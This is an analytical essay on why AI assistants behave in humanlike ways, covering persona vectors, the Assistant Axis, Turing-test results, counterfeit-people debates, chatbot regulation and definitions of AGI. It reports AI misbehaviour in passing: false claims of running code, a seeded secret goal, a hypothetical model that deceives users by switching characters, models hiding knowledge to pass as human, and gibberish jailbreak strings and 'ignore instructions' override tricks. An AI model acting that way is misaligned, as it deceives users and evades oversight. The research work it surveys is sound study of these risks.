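Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to find a trait in a model. A program takes the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the average difference in the model's internal activity between replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. In two small open models, adding the vector for evil, sycophancy or making up facts to that activity produced the corresponding behaviour.

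The researchers then trained models on data that would normally give them these traits, including wrong answers to mathematics problems. Subtracting the vectors after training removed much of the unwanted behaviour but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors during training worked better, with little or no loss on the MMLU exam. The researchers compare this to a vaccine. The added vector already makes the model more evil, so the model doesn't have to become more evil itself to fit the data, and the researchers can remove the vector when training ends.

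These traits appear to come from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pre-training still controlled the same traits in the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in base models' internal activity as in chat models'. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct information about the Assistant, but it picked up some of the characters' traits and habits. This is good evidence that models represent the Assistant partly as they represent people.

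### The Assistant's place among the characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models could play. They told each model to act as 275 characters, from editors to ghosts, and asked every character the same 240 questions. They then averaged the model's internal activity for each character and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most.

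In all three models, this direction ran from figures such as bards, ghosts and hermits to consultants, reviewers and analysts. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's average activity as the Assistant and as the other characters. A language model helped write the list of characters, so the direction might partly reflect odd choices, such as a leviathan. But the researchers found a similar pattern among 240 traits, running from flippant and bitter to calm and methodical.

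When the researchers pushed a model away from the Assistant, it became more likely to stop identifying itself as an AI. Alibaba's Qwen model, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally named its developer, but after a push it said it was born in São Paulo. Base models pushed along the same axis towards the Assistant more often completed the words "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Much of the Assistant's character therefore seems to come from helpful human professionals.

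Models could also drift away from the Assistant persona even when no one was trying to make them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it while helping with code, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Characters far from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmful requests, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and an angel was much safer than a demon at the same distance.

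To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ (tau) is the minimum position allowed on that axis. If v has length 1, then h·v is the model's position on the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2. This is less than 0, so the formula adds 2v and moves the model back to 5. A model at 7 is already above the minimum, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

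The researchers tested this limit on prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful persona. In two models, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so a developer could use it but an ordinary ChatGPT user could not.

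### Humanlike by default

Marks and colleagues say Claude would behave in humanlike ways even if Anthropic did not aim for this. They agree that Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational, warm and empathetic, but they write that the company "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like", even if it tried.

Some of their examples are behaviors that a designer would be unlikely to want. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

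This is strong evidence against the view that developers got humanlike assistants because they set out to make them. It comes from people who train such systems, and experiments on other companies' models support it. Nobody gains from an assistant that panics, even if a company that sells a likeable assistant might prefer to call its likeness to humans natural.

The statement applies to assistants made from language models, not to AI in general. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reward alone, with no human games to imitate and no persona. Developers of assistants chose to start with human writing instead, largely because it contains so much knowledge and skill, and this gave the assistants a humanlike character.

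The dialogue format also matters. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. Pre-training on human writing explains why a model can play humanlike characters, but not why a company would present one of them to every user.

### What designers still choose

In replies to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist gave designers more of the responsibility, arguing that most or all of the important qualities of existing assistants came either from choices people made early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or from models filling in details that people could have specified. nostalgebraist considered even having the Assistant think of itself as an AI a choice, though the right one because it was honest.

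The persona theory implies that small training choices can have unexpected effects. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret. Training it to say that it has no instructions would work, but would also give the model evidence that the Assistant is a liar. Marks and colleagues therefore prefer training it to admit that it has instructions and decline to reveal them. They also worry that a model trained to deny having emotions might infer that the Assistant has emotions and is hiding them.

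Companies also publish documents describing what they want their models to be like. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes Claude will have and explains why. Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new archetype, because fiction offers few examples of a character who is comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to conduct. Its chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then the user's. It also gives guidance on matters such as honesty and tone.

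The two documents may differ more in style than in effect. A model that learns to follow a chain of command also learns something about the sort of character who would follow one. nostalgebraist argued that developers are always "making some guy with some set of traits", and that those who don't think of this as writing a character do it with less care.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes shaping the Assistant's persona from the beginning of pre-training. According to the paper, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and may bring along values that nobody intended. Starting earlier could avoid this. It would also make a future assistant's persona much more deliberately designed than those of current assistants.

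### Reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person

Yudkowsky warned in 2006 against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place. Marks and colleagues recommend a similar method, but only for the Assistant, not for the underlying model. They reason that if Claude dislikes answering harmful requests, it will probably also dislike the prospect of being retrained to answer them.

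Others think researchers already do too much of this. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, for example, at first believed the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences in sign language. He later studied the video recordings and concluded Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

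The criticism that this research relies on anecdotes applies to Claude's blazer, but not to the experiments in which researchers strengthened a feature and measured the change in behaviour. The persona theory can even make researchers more sceptical about apparent scheming. Anthropic's researchers once wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by saying that its goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it was borrowing from stories about dangerous AI, since nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that goal. A model that plays a schemer while it has access to real computers could still do damage.

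The demand for a strong theory is harder to meet. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, then apologised and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. That may be true, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a failure to play the character, very little can count against it. The most convincing evidence comes from predictions that could easily have failed, such as the one about the effect of asking for insecure code.

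Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, are more concerned about what researchers overlook. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but argue that such assumptions can limit research. Two of their examples are the assumptions that models have to reason in ordinary language and that researchers should test them with exams meant for people.

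In another example, from security, researchers have found strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Someone who thought of the Assistant only as a helpful professional would not have looked for these strings, because gibberish doesn't persuade professionals. Reasoning about character is probably a good way to choose training examples but won't reveal every weakness in a system.

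### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only thing in a chat model that pursues goals. If it is, developers could make the model safe by giving the Assistant good intentions. At the other extreme, the model might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. People often picture such a model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a 1936 story by H. P. Lovecraft. Lambert notes that Alexander used the image in his 2023 post on janus.

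In a less dramatic scenario, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, but the system would still be deceiving its users. A researcher who examined only the characters could miss this deception.

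One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Researchers wrote a message in which a *user* tossed a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, then had the model continue the message. In the continuations, the coin landed on the side of the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The base model showed little preference. The experiment can't show whether the model as a whole has acquired the Assistant's preferences or the Assistant's character just leaks into other text.

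Marks and colleagues also doubt that the theory will stay as useful. Models learn their characters in pre-training, so longer and more intensive post-training could produce goals and methods that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training. But nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, had the impression that assistants' personas were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable.

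## Language models pass the Turing test and humanlikeness is treated as a hazard, 2023–2026

A chat assistant in its usual persona would lose Turing's imitation game as soon as a judge asked what it was, because it would say it was an AI, but the same model may win with a different persona. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with several models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and judges chose one of the models as the human more often than they chose the real person.

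### Two conversations at once

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first released their results in March 2025. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 adds an experiment with longer conversations.

Jones and Bergen had earlier tried a simpler game, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. In one experiment, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. But a judge who trusts everybody would pass any program in that game. In the three-party game, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and knows that one is a machine. Judges had picked out earlier language models more than 90% of the time in this version.

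Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. After five minutes at most, the judge chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that speed wouldn't give it away.

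OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were each tested with two prompts. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. They also supplied recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as the pay or the psychology courses on offer. The second prompt added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The test also included GPT-4o, without the persona, and a version of ELIZA for comparison.

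The machines won the following shares of their games, meaning that the judge chose the machine as the human:

| | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5 with persona** | 69% | 76% |
| **Llama 3.1 with persona** | 45% | 65% |
| **Llama 3.1 without persona** | 26% | 47% |
| **GPT-4.5 without persona** | 28% | 42% |
| **ELIZA** | 18% | 27% |
| **GPT-4o without persona** | 17% | 25% |

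Across all 1,023 games, GPT-4.5 won 73% with the persona and 36% without it. Llama won 56% and 38%.

Hayes and Ford objected in 1995 that a machine passes this kind of test when judges fail to detect a difference between it and a person. ELIZA's result partly answers this objection. Inattentive judges would have chosen ELIZA as the human about half the time, but the actual judges chose it in only 23% of games, so they could tell at least one machine from a person. Llama's result among the students is still open to the objection, because it depends on judges showing no clear preference, and with 108 games its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's result is stronger because its 73% win rate is well above half.

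Judges mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human 73% of the time. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the model just as often, so it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and that a machine can seem more human than most people, just as it can write better poetry than most. They argue that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, and that GPT-4.5 matched the idea of a person, and avoided the idea of an AI, better than many real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been playing introverted 19-year-olds.

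### Why the persona mattered more than knowledge

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its reasoning. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 could give far more information than ELIZA on almost any subject, but this did little to make it seem human.

The model had also received a clear goal. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen worked that out themselves by trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and keeping the combinations that did best. This selection doesn't undermine the win rates, which come from new games with hypotheses registered in advance, but part of the credit for the deception belongs to Jones and Bergen's psychological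 insight.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked about facts or set problems in only 12%, though this is what Turing had imagined when he suggested sums and chess positions. Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of writing, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, and some said they just had a feeling.

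Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something strange or used a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. In 1991, Weintraub had suggested typing gibberish to expose his own program, but the Loebner rules forbade it. The San Diego test allowed gibberish, but few judges thought to try it.

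Judges who identified a witness as human because of something it didn't know were among the most accurate. One correctly chose a witness because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass as human, a model therefore has to hide what it knows, as Turing's imagined player did when it paused over a sum. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human for similar reasons, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

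Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can't explain the result, because a model that wins half its games must seem more human than half of the people it plays against. I'm not entirely convinced, because a judge who goes by slang and typing errors will pick a model with the right slang over a real person who writes carefully. A typical conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side, so judges had little time to look for anything deeper.

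### Fifteen minutes

In the added experiment, Jones and Bergen gave judges more time. They recruited 205 new people through Prolific and required them to keep talking for the full 15 minutes, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

The extra time may have helped judges against ELIZA, which had won 27% of its shorter games against Prolific workers, but it didn't enable them to identify either language model. GPT-5's lead over the humans was barely statistically significant, and its win rate was lower than the older GPT-4.5's 76% with the same population. Either the model or the time limit could explain the lower rate, since both changed.

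Judges who knew a lot about language models, or often used chatbots, were no better at spotting the models. But none of the judges were recruited for their expertise, and they had no feedback to learn from. Jones and Bergen think expert judges, larger incentives, practice or conversations lasting hours might produce different results.

### What passing the test means

News reports such as *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) presented the result as long-awaited. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about what it means. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed.

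The effect of the persona supports the middle position, at least in that passing is not a good measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, though it was equally intelligent in both cases. This doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence, and its ability in mathematics and programming is much better evidence that it is intelligent. Bergen told Dolan that the test is increasingly measuring humanlikeness.

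The result also suggests that developers did not build chat assistants to pass the Turing test, since Jones and Bergen had to replace the Assistant with another character for the models to do well. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, summarises a *Science* article that attributes a more modest influence to Turing. According to the article, researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on humanlike intelligence still affects how people discuss AGI and superintelligence.

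*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, extended the comparison beyond chat. Mengmi Zhang, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues, who had described the approach in earlier drafts, collected answers from people and machines on three language tasks and three visual ones, then asked judges which answers were human. In one task, a player sees a word and replies with another it brings to mind. In a second, the machine has to predict where a person would look in a picture.

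In those drafts, machines came close to passing as people in both language and vision. But simple computer programs told the answers apart better than human judges did, so the machines' answers still differed from people's in ways that people failed to notice. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games can't reveal such differences, because the judge is always a person. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on conventional performance measures, which is direct evidence that being humanlike and being human-level are separate achievements.

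Companies have begun to run similar tests over video. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that Tavus, a San Francisco company, had tested a model that talks in live video. The model can nod, interrupt and change its expression while the other person is speaking. After one-minute calls, 26 of 54 people (48%) thought they had been talking to a real person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system.

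Tavus called this the first pass of a "video Turing test". That is generous, since 48% would suggest the model was indistinguishable from a person only if the same people also doubted half of all real callers. It is still a large increase from 2.4%. Loebner had offered a prize for a program that people could mistake for a person, whereas Tavus says it has limited access to a small group of trusted testers because people could easily make that mistake with its model.

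### Counterfeit people

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called in *The Atlantic* for a ban on counterfeit people, meaning AI systems that can pass for real people online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them on, as the law does with counterfeit money.

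Dennett's argument was about politics as much as fraud. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and he thought that whoever controls people's attention can manipulate that consent. Counterfeit people can exploit our fears and anxieties so effectively that they would give this control to the richest and most powerful companies and governments. Even a perfectly obedient machine with no goals of its own could pose this danger.

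The comparison with money explains why honest people would suffer too. Once forged banknotes are common, shopkeepers start to doubt real ones, and someone who has been fooled by several chatbots may likewise stop answering strangers who are really in trouble. Jones and Bergen use Dennett's phrase and make the same point about the value of human contact. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it.

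The philosopher Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted how scathing it was about an AI community that included many of his admirers. Three years later, Dennett's central premise, that a machine can pass for a person in many online settings, looks right. Whether this endangers civilisation is much less certain. Jones and Bergen's participants knew that one witness was a machine, and the experiment didn't measure whether a model could get anybody's vote or savings.

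Dennett's remedy is harder to defend than his premise. He proposed something like the hidden patterns on banknotes that stop photocopiers from reproducing them, but nobody controls who may write a sentence the way a central bank controls the design of its notes. Meta also published Llama 3.1's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a model that judges couldn't tell from a person, and Meta can't add a warning to every copy.

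### Suleyman's case against building a person

Dennett worried about people who don't know they are talking to a machine, while Mustafa Suleyman worried about people who do know but come to believe that the machine is conscious. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, published his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* in August 2025.

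Suleyman expected that developers could build what he called seemingly conscious AI within two or three years. It would combine fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims about its own experiences, and the ability to set goals and act on them. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. He worried that many people would become convinced that such a system could suffer, and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship while neglecting the interests of people and animals. He wanted companies to keep the useful abilities and leave out the signs of consciousness.

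Suleyman also wrote that such a system would not emerge by accident, because somebody would have to engineer it. Anthropic's view is that assistants trained on human writing act like people by default, but the two claims mostly concern different features. A model can pick up talk of "our ancestors" from its training text, while a company has to build and pay for a memory that lasts for years. Suleyman's advice is therefore most practical for features that developers add on purpose.

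One difficulty with Suleyman's proposal is that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. If a future system were conscious, training it never to say so would remove one of the few signs that might lead anyone to investigate. The proposal therefore makes most sense if AI systems are very unlikely to become conscious.

Microsoft still used some humanlike design. In October 2025, it gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face called Mico, which reacts to what users tell it.

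### Measuring humanlike behaviour

Concern about humanlike chatbots dates back to Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, but by 2025 researchers were measuring specific humanlike behaviours in individual models. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 of these behaviours, including claims to have a body, expressions of feeling and attempts to build a relationship with the user. A language model played the user in conversations about friendship, life coaching, careers and planning, and other models labelled the behaviours in the replies.

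The four chat models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested behaved much alike. They often used "I", and they built relationships by expressing empathy and validating what the user had said. More than half of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test of a single reply would have missed them. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot, and confirmed that these behaviours affected how humanlike people thought it was.

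Developers can use these measurements to check whether a new version of a chatbot has become more intimate with its users. Such a check might have helped OpenAI before it released its flattering update in April 2025. The measurements can't show whether the behaviours are harmful, because a chatbot's empathy could comfort a user in one conversation and encourage dependence in another.

### Do users want it?

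If customers prefer humanlike chatbots, commercial demand could explain why companies make them. *HumT DumT* (2025), by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, tests whether users prefer them, using a measure of humanlike tone called HumT. HumT uses a language model to estimate whether a passage reads more like something "he" or "she" said or something "it" said. The researchers applied it to existing collections of replies that users had compared and rated.

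In many contexts, people preferred the less humanlike reply. Humanlike tone correlated with warmth, social closeness, femininity and low status. The researchers link these associations to risks such as stereotyping and overreliance on chatbots. They used the measure to train a model to sound less humanlike, a method they call DumT, and the model still performed well.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people generally want a chatbot to sound like a person, though the preferred replies may also have been better in other ways. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula will probably prefer a reply that gets to the point, which chatty replies often don't. The results also come from general-purpose assistants, so they may not apply to people who pay for a companion chatbot, where the main attraction is a relationship.

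Some of those people do seem to benefit. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot eased people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that feeling heard was an important reason. An assistant that asks follow-up questions in ordinary language is also easier to use than a manual, particularly for someone who doesn't know the technical terms.

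The longer-term evidence is less encouraging. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A sensible policy would try to keep the comfort people get from talking to a chatbot without encouraging them to replace their friends with it, but the chatbot's warmth can contribute to both.

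Díaz and colleagues held focus groups with 30 technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers and writers, and found that they meant different things by "humanlike". The workers described hazards of humanlike products for individual users, their own professions and society. But an engineer might use the word for a model's reasoning and a designer for its small talk, so they could agree to make a product less humanlike and then change different things. Díaz and colleagues conclude that workers need clearer concepts before they can reduce the risks.

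### Rules on humanlike chatbots

A reader who reposted part of Dennett's essay in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) thought its proposed law sensible and wondered whether anyone was campaigning for it. California already had a narrow version, which since 2019 had made it illegal to use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

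California went further with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their "human-like responses" and their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service. SB 243 requires operators to:

- tell users clearly that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
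- have a published procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide or self-harm;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

People whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The EU's AI Act applies to a much wider range of systems. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI. The main exception is when this would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has had at least some effect on what companies release. 张 reports that Tavus is developing a compulsory disclosure feature and won't launch the full version of its video model until it has dealt with such legal questions.

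Disclosure is a good remedy for the danger Dennett described if the operator obeys the law, but a fraudster running a copy of Llama won't. Disclosure does much less about attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary and Blake Lemoine both knew they were talking to a program, so they would have learned nothing new from a reminder every three hours.

China's internet regulator addressed attachment more directly in draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, published in December 2025. The draft covers products that simulate human personality and communicate with users emotionally. Besides disclosure, it would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave the conversation, and a person to take over when a user explicitly threatens suicide. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, which could mean monitoring private conversations. The draft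 would also forbid providers from designing products to replace users' social contact.

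## From matching people to replacing them, 2018–2026

In April 2018, two months before it released its first GPT model, OpenAI published a charter that made human work the standard for AI. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't require humanlike behavior, so a system could meet it without being able to make small talk. But the system must act on its own. A tool that made every accountant ten times faster wouldn't qualify, because accountants would still decide what to do with it.

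The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took the charter to mean that OpenAI wanted machines smarter than people. The charter's definition is narrower, since people have many abilities that nobody pays for.

### Jobs or abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, left work out of it. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points:

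| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **Reasoning about new problems** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Storing long-term memories** | 0 | 0 |
| **Retrieving long-term memories** | 4 | 4 |
| **Vision** | 0 | 4 |
| **Hearing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | 27 | 57 |

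GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Developers work around this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as memory, partly because they become expensive and unreliable on work that lasts for weeks. The worry is reasonable, but excluding workarounds makes their definition depend partly on how a system works internally. An employer might not care whether an agent remembers last week's meeting or rereads the minutes.

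*A Definition of AGI* is unusually clear about which human it means, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for this. The 2026 paper also points out that the choice of weights doesn't come from the psychological theory. If storing memories had zero weight and the other nine abilities were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 63%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people and so makes human labour obsolete. They argue that earning money is poor evidence of general intelligence, since the iPhone earns billions without having any. But according to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's more recent statement of its aims,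 *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), mentions AGI twice without defining it.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the goal. They describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, even though its scientific or social merits don't justify it. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economic value. A company has good reason to pursue economic value, but the most profitable system may not be the most useful one, especially for people whom companies tend to overlook. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

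They reject the reply that researchers only need a better definition of AGI. People usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, they argue, which conflicts with having many goals, and the term encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. This is a good argument against making AGI the only goal, but a weaker argument against letting some laboratories pursue it. "Benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, although researchers know how to test whether a particular product helps the people who use it.

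### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who later helped write *A Definition of AGI*, made the best-known argument that the human standard does economic harm. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues in four steps:

1. **Imitation.** Researchers need projects that are new, useful and possible. Copying something people already do is attractive because people are proof that it can be done.
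2. **Substitution.** A machine that can do a worker's tasks lets an employer replace the worker. Labour is the largest cost at almost every company, and American tax law adds to the temptation. In 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.
3. **Lost bargaining power.** Workers can insist on good pay and a say in decisions while a company needs what they know. Nobody can remove that knowledge from a person's head and sell it, but a company can own a machine that has it.
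4. **The trap.** Wealth and political power pass to the machine's owners. A government could still share out the gains, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to make it do so.

Brynjolfsson wants more technology to augment workers, without slowing technology down. He thinks this would create more wealth and spread it more widely. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and very cheap pots, but they would still have treated diseases by bloodletting. Most of the value economies have added since then has come from new products and services.

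The link between imitation and substitution is weaker than the name "Turing Trap" suggests, because a machine can replace people without resembling them. In the 19th century, an American undertaker called Almon Strowger reportedly suspected a telephone operator of diverting his customers to her husband, also an undertaker. Strowger wanted to get rid of operators and had no interest in how they thought. He invented a switch that connected calls automatically, and a job that once employed more than 200,000 Americans has almost disappeared.

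The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb tell this story in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), but their main objection concerns what happens to workers. They argue that automating a rare skill can help everyone who lacks it. In their model, a product requires two tasks, and output is limited by whichever task gets less done:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Only specialists are good at the first task, but anyone can do the second. Suppose one specialist and two other workers each have two hours. The specialist does an hour of each task and produces 1 unit. The others can't do the first task well enough to be worth hiring, so each earns 0.6 elsewhere, at 0.3 an hour.

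Now suppose AI can do the first task. All three people can spend both hours on the second, which would produce 2 units each. Dividing the job between a person and a machine wastes 40% of this, leaving 1.2, and the AI costs a fifth of what remains, leaving 0.96:

| | Most they can earn before AI | Most they can earn with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The specialist** | 1 | 0.96 |
| **Each of the others** | 0.6 | 0.96 |
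| **All three** | 2.2 | 2.88 |

The specialist loses a little and the others gain a lot. If every worker were a specialist, AI would only make them poorer, which is what Brynjolfsson fears.

London's taxi drivers, for example, typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and a free app can now give anyone directions. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but the same technology has let many more people drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. In a call centre that Brynjolfsson helped to study, software that suggested what to say made the least skilled workers much more productive but did little for the best.

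These examples show that automating a task doesn't always hurt workers as a group, though the number of Uber drivers doesn't measure how well they live. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also admit that the owners of AI might keep most of the gains. The biggest limit on their argument is that it requires a second task that people still do. A diagnostic program might help nurses take over some of a doctor's work, but a system that met OpenAI's definition would outperform the nurses too. Their argument is therefore convincing for systems that automate part of a job, but much less so for the goal in OpenAI's charter.

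Safety researchers have taken up the idea of lost bargaining power. Jan Kulveit and several colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and could stop serving them if AI did that work instead. This danger comes from machines that do people's jobs well, while the dangers Wiener and Omohundro described required an AI with the wrong goal. The difference suggests that researchers saw a new danger because their view of what AI is for had changed.

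### Tests made from paid work

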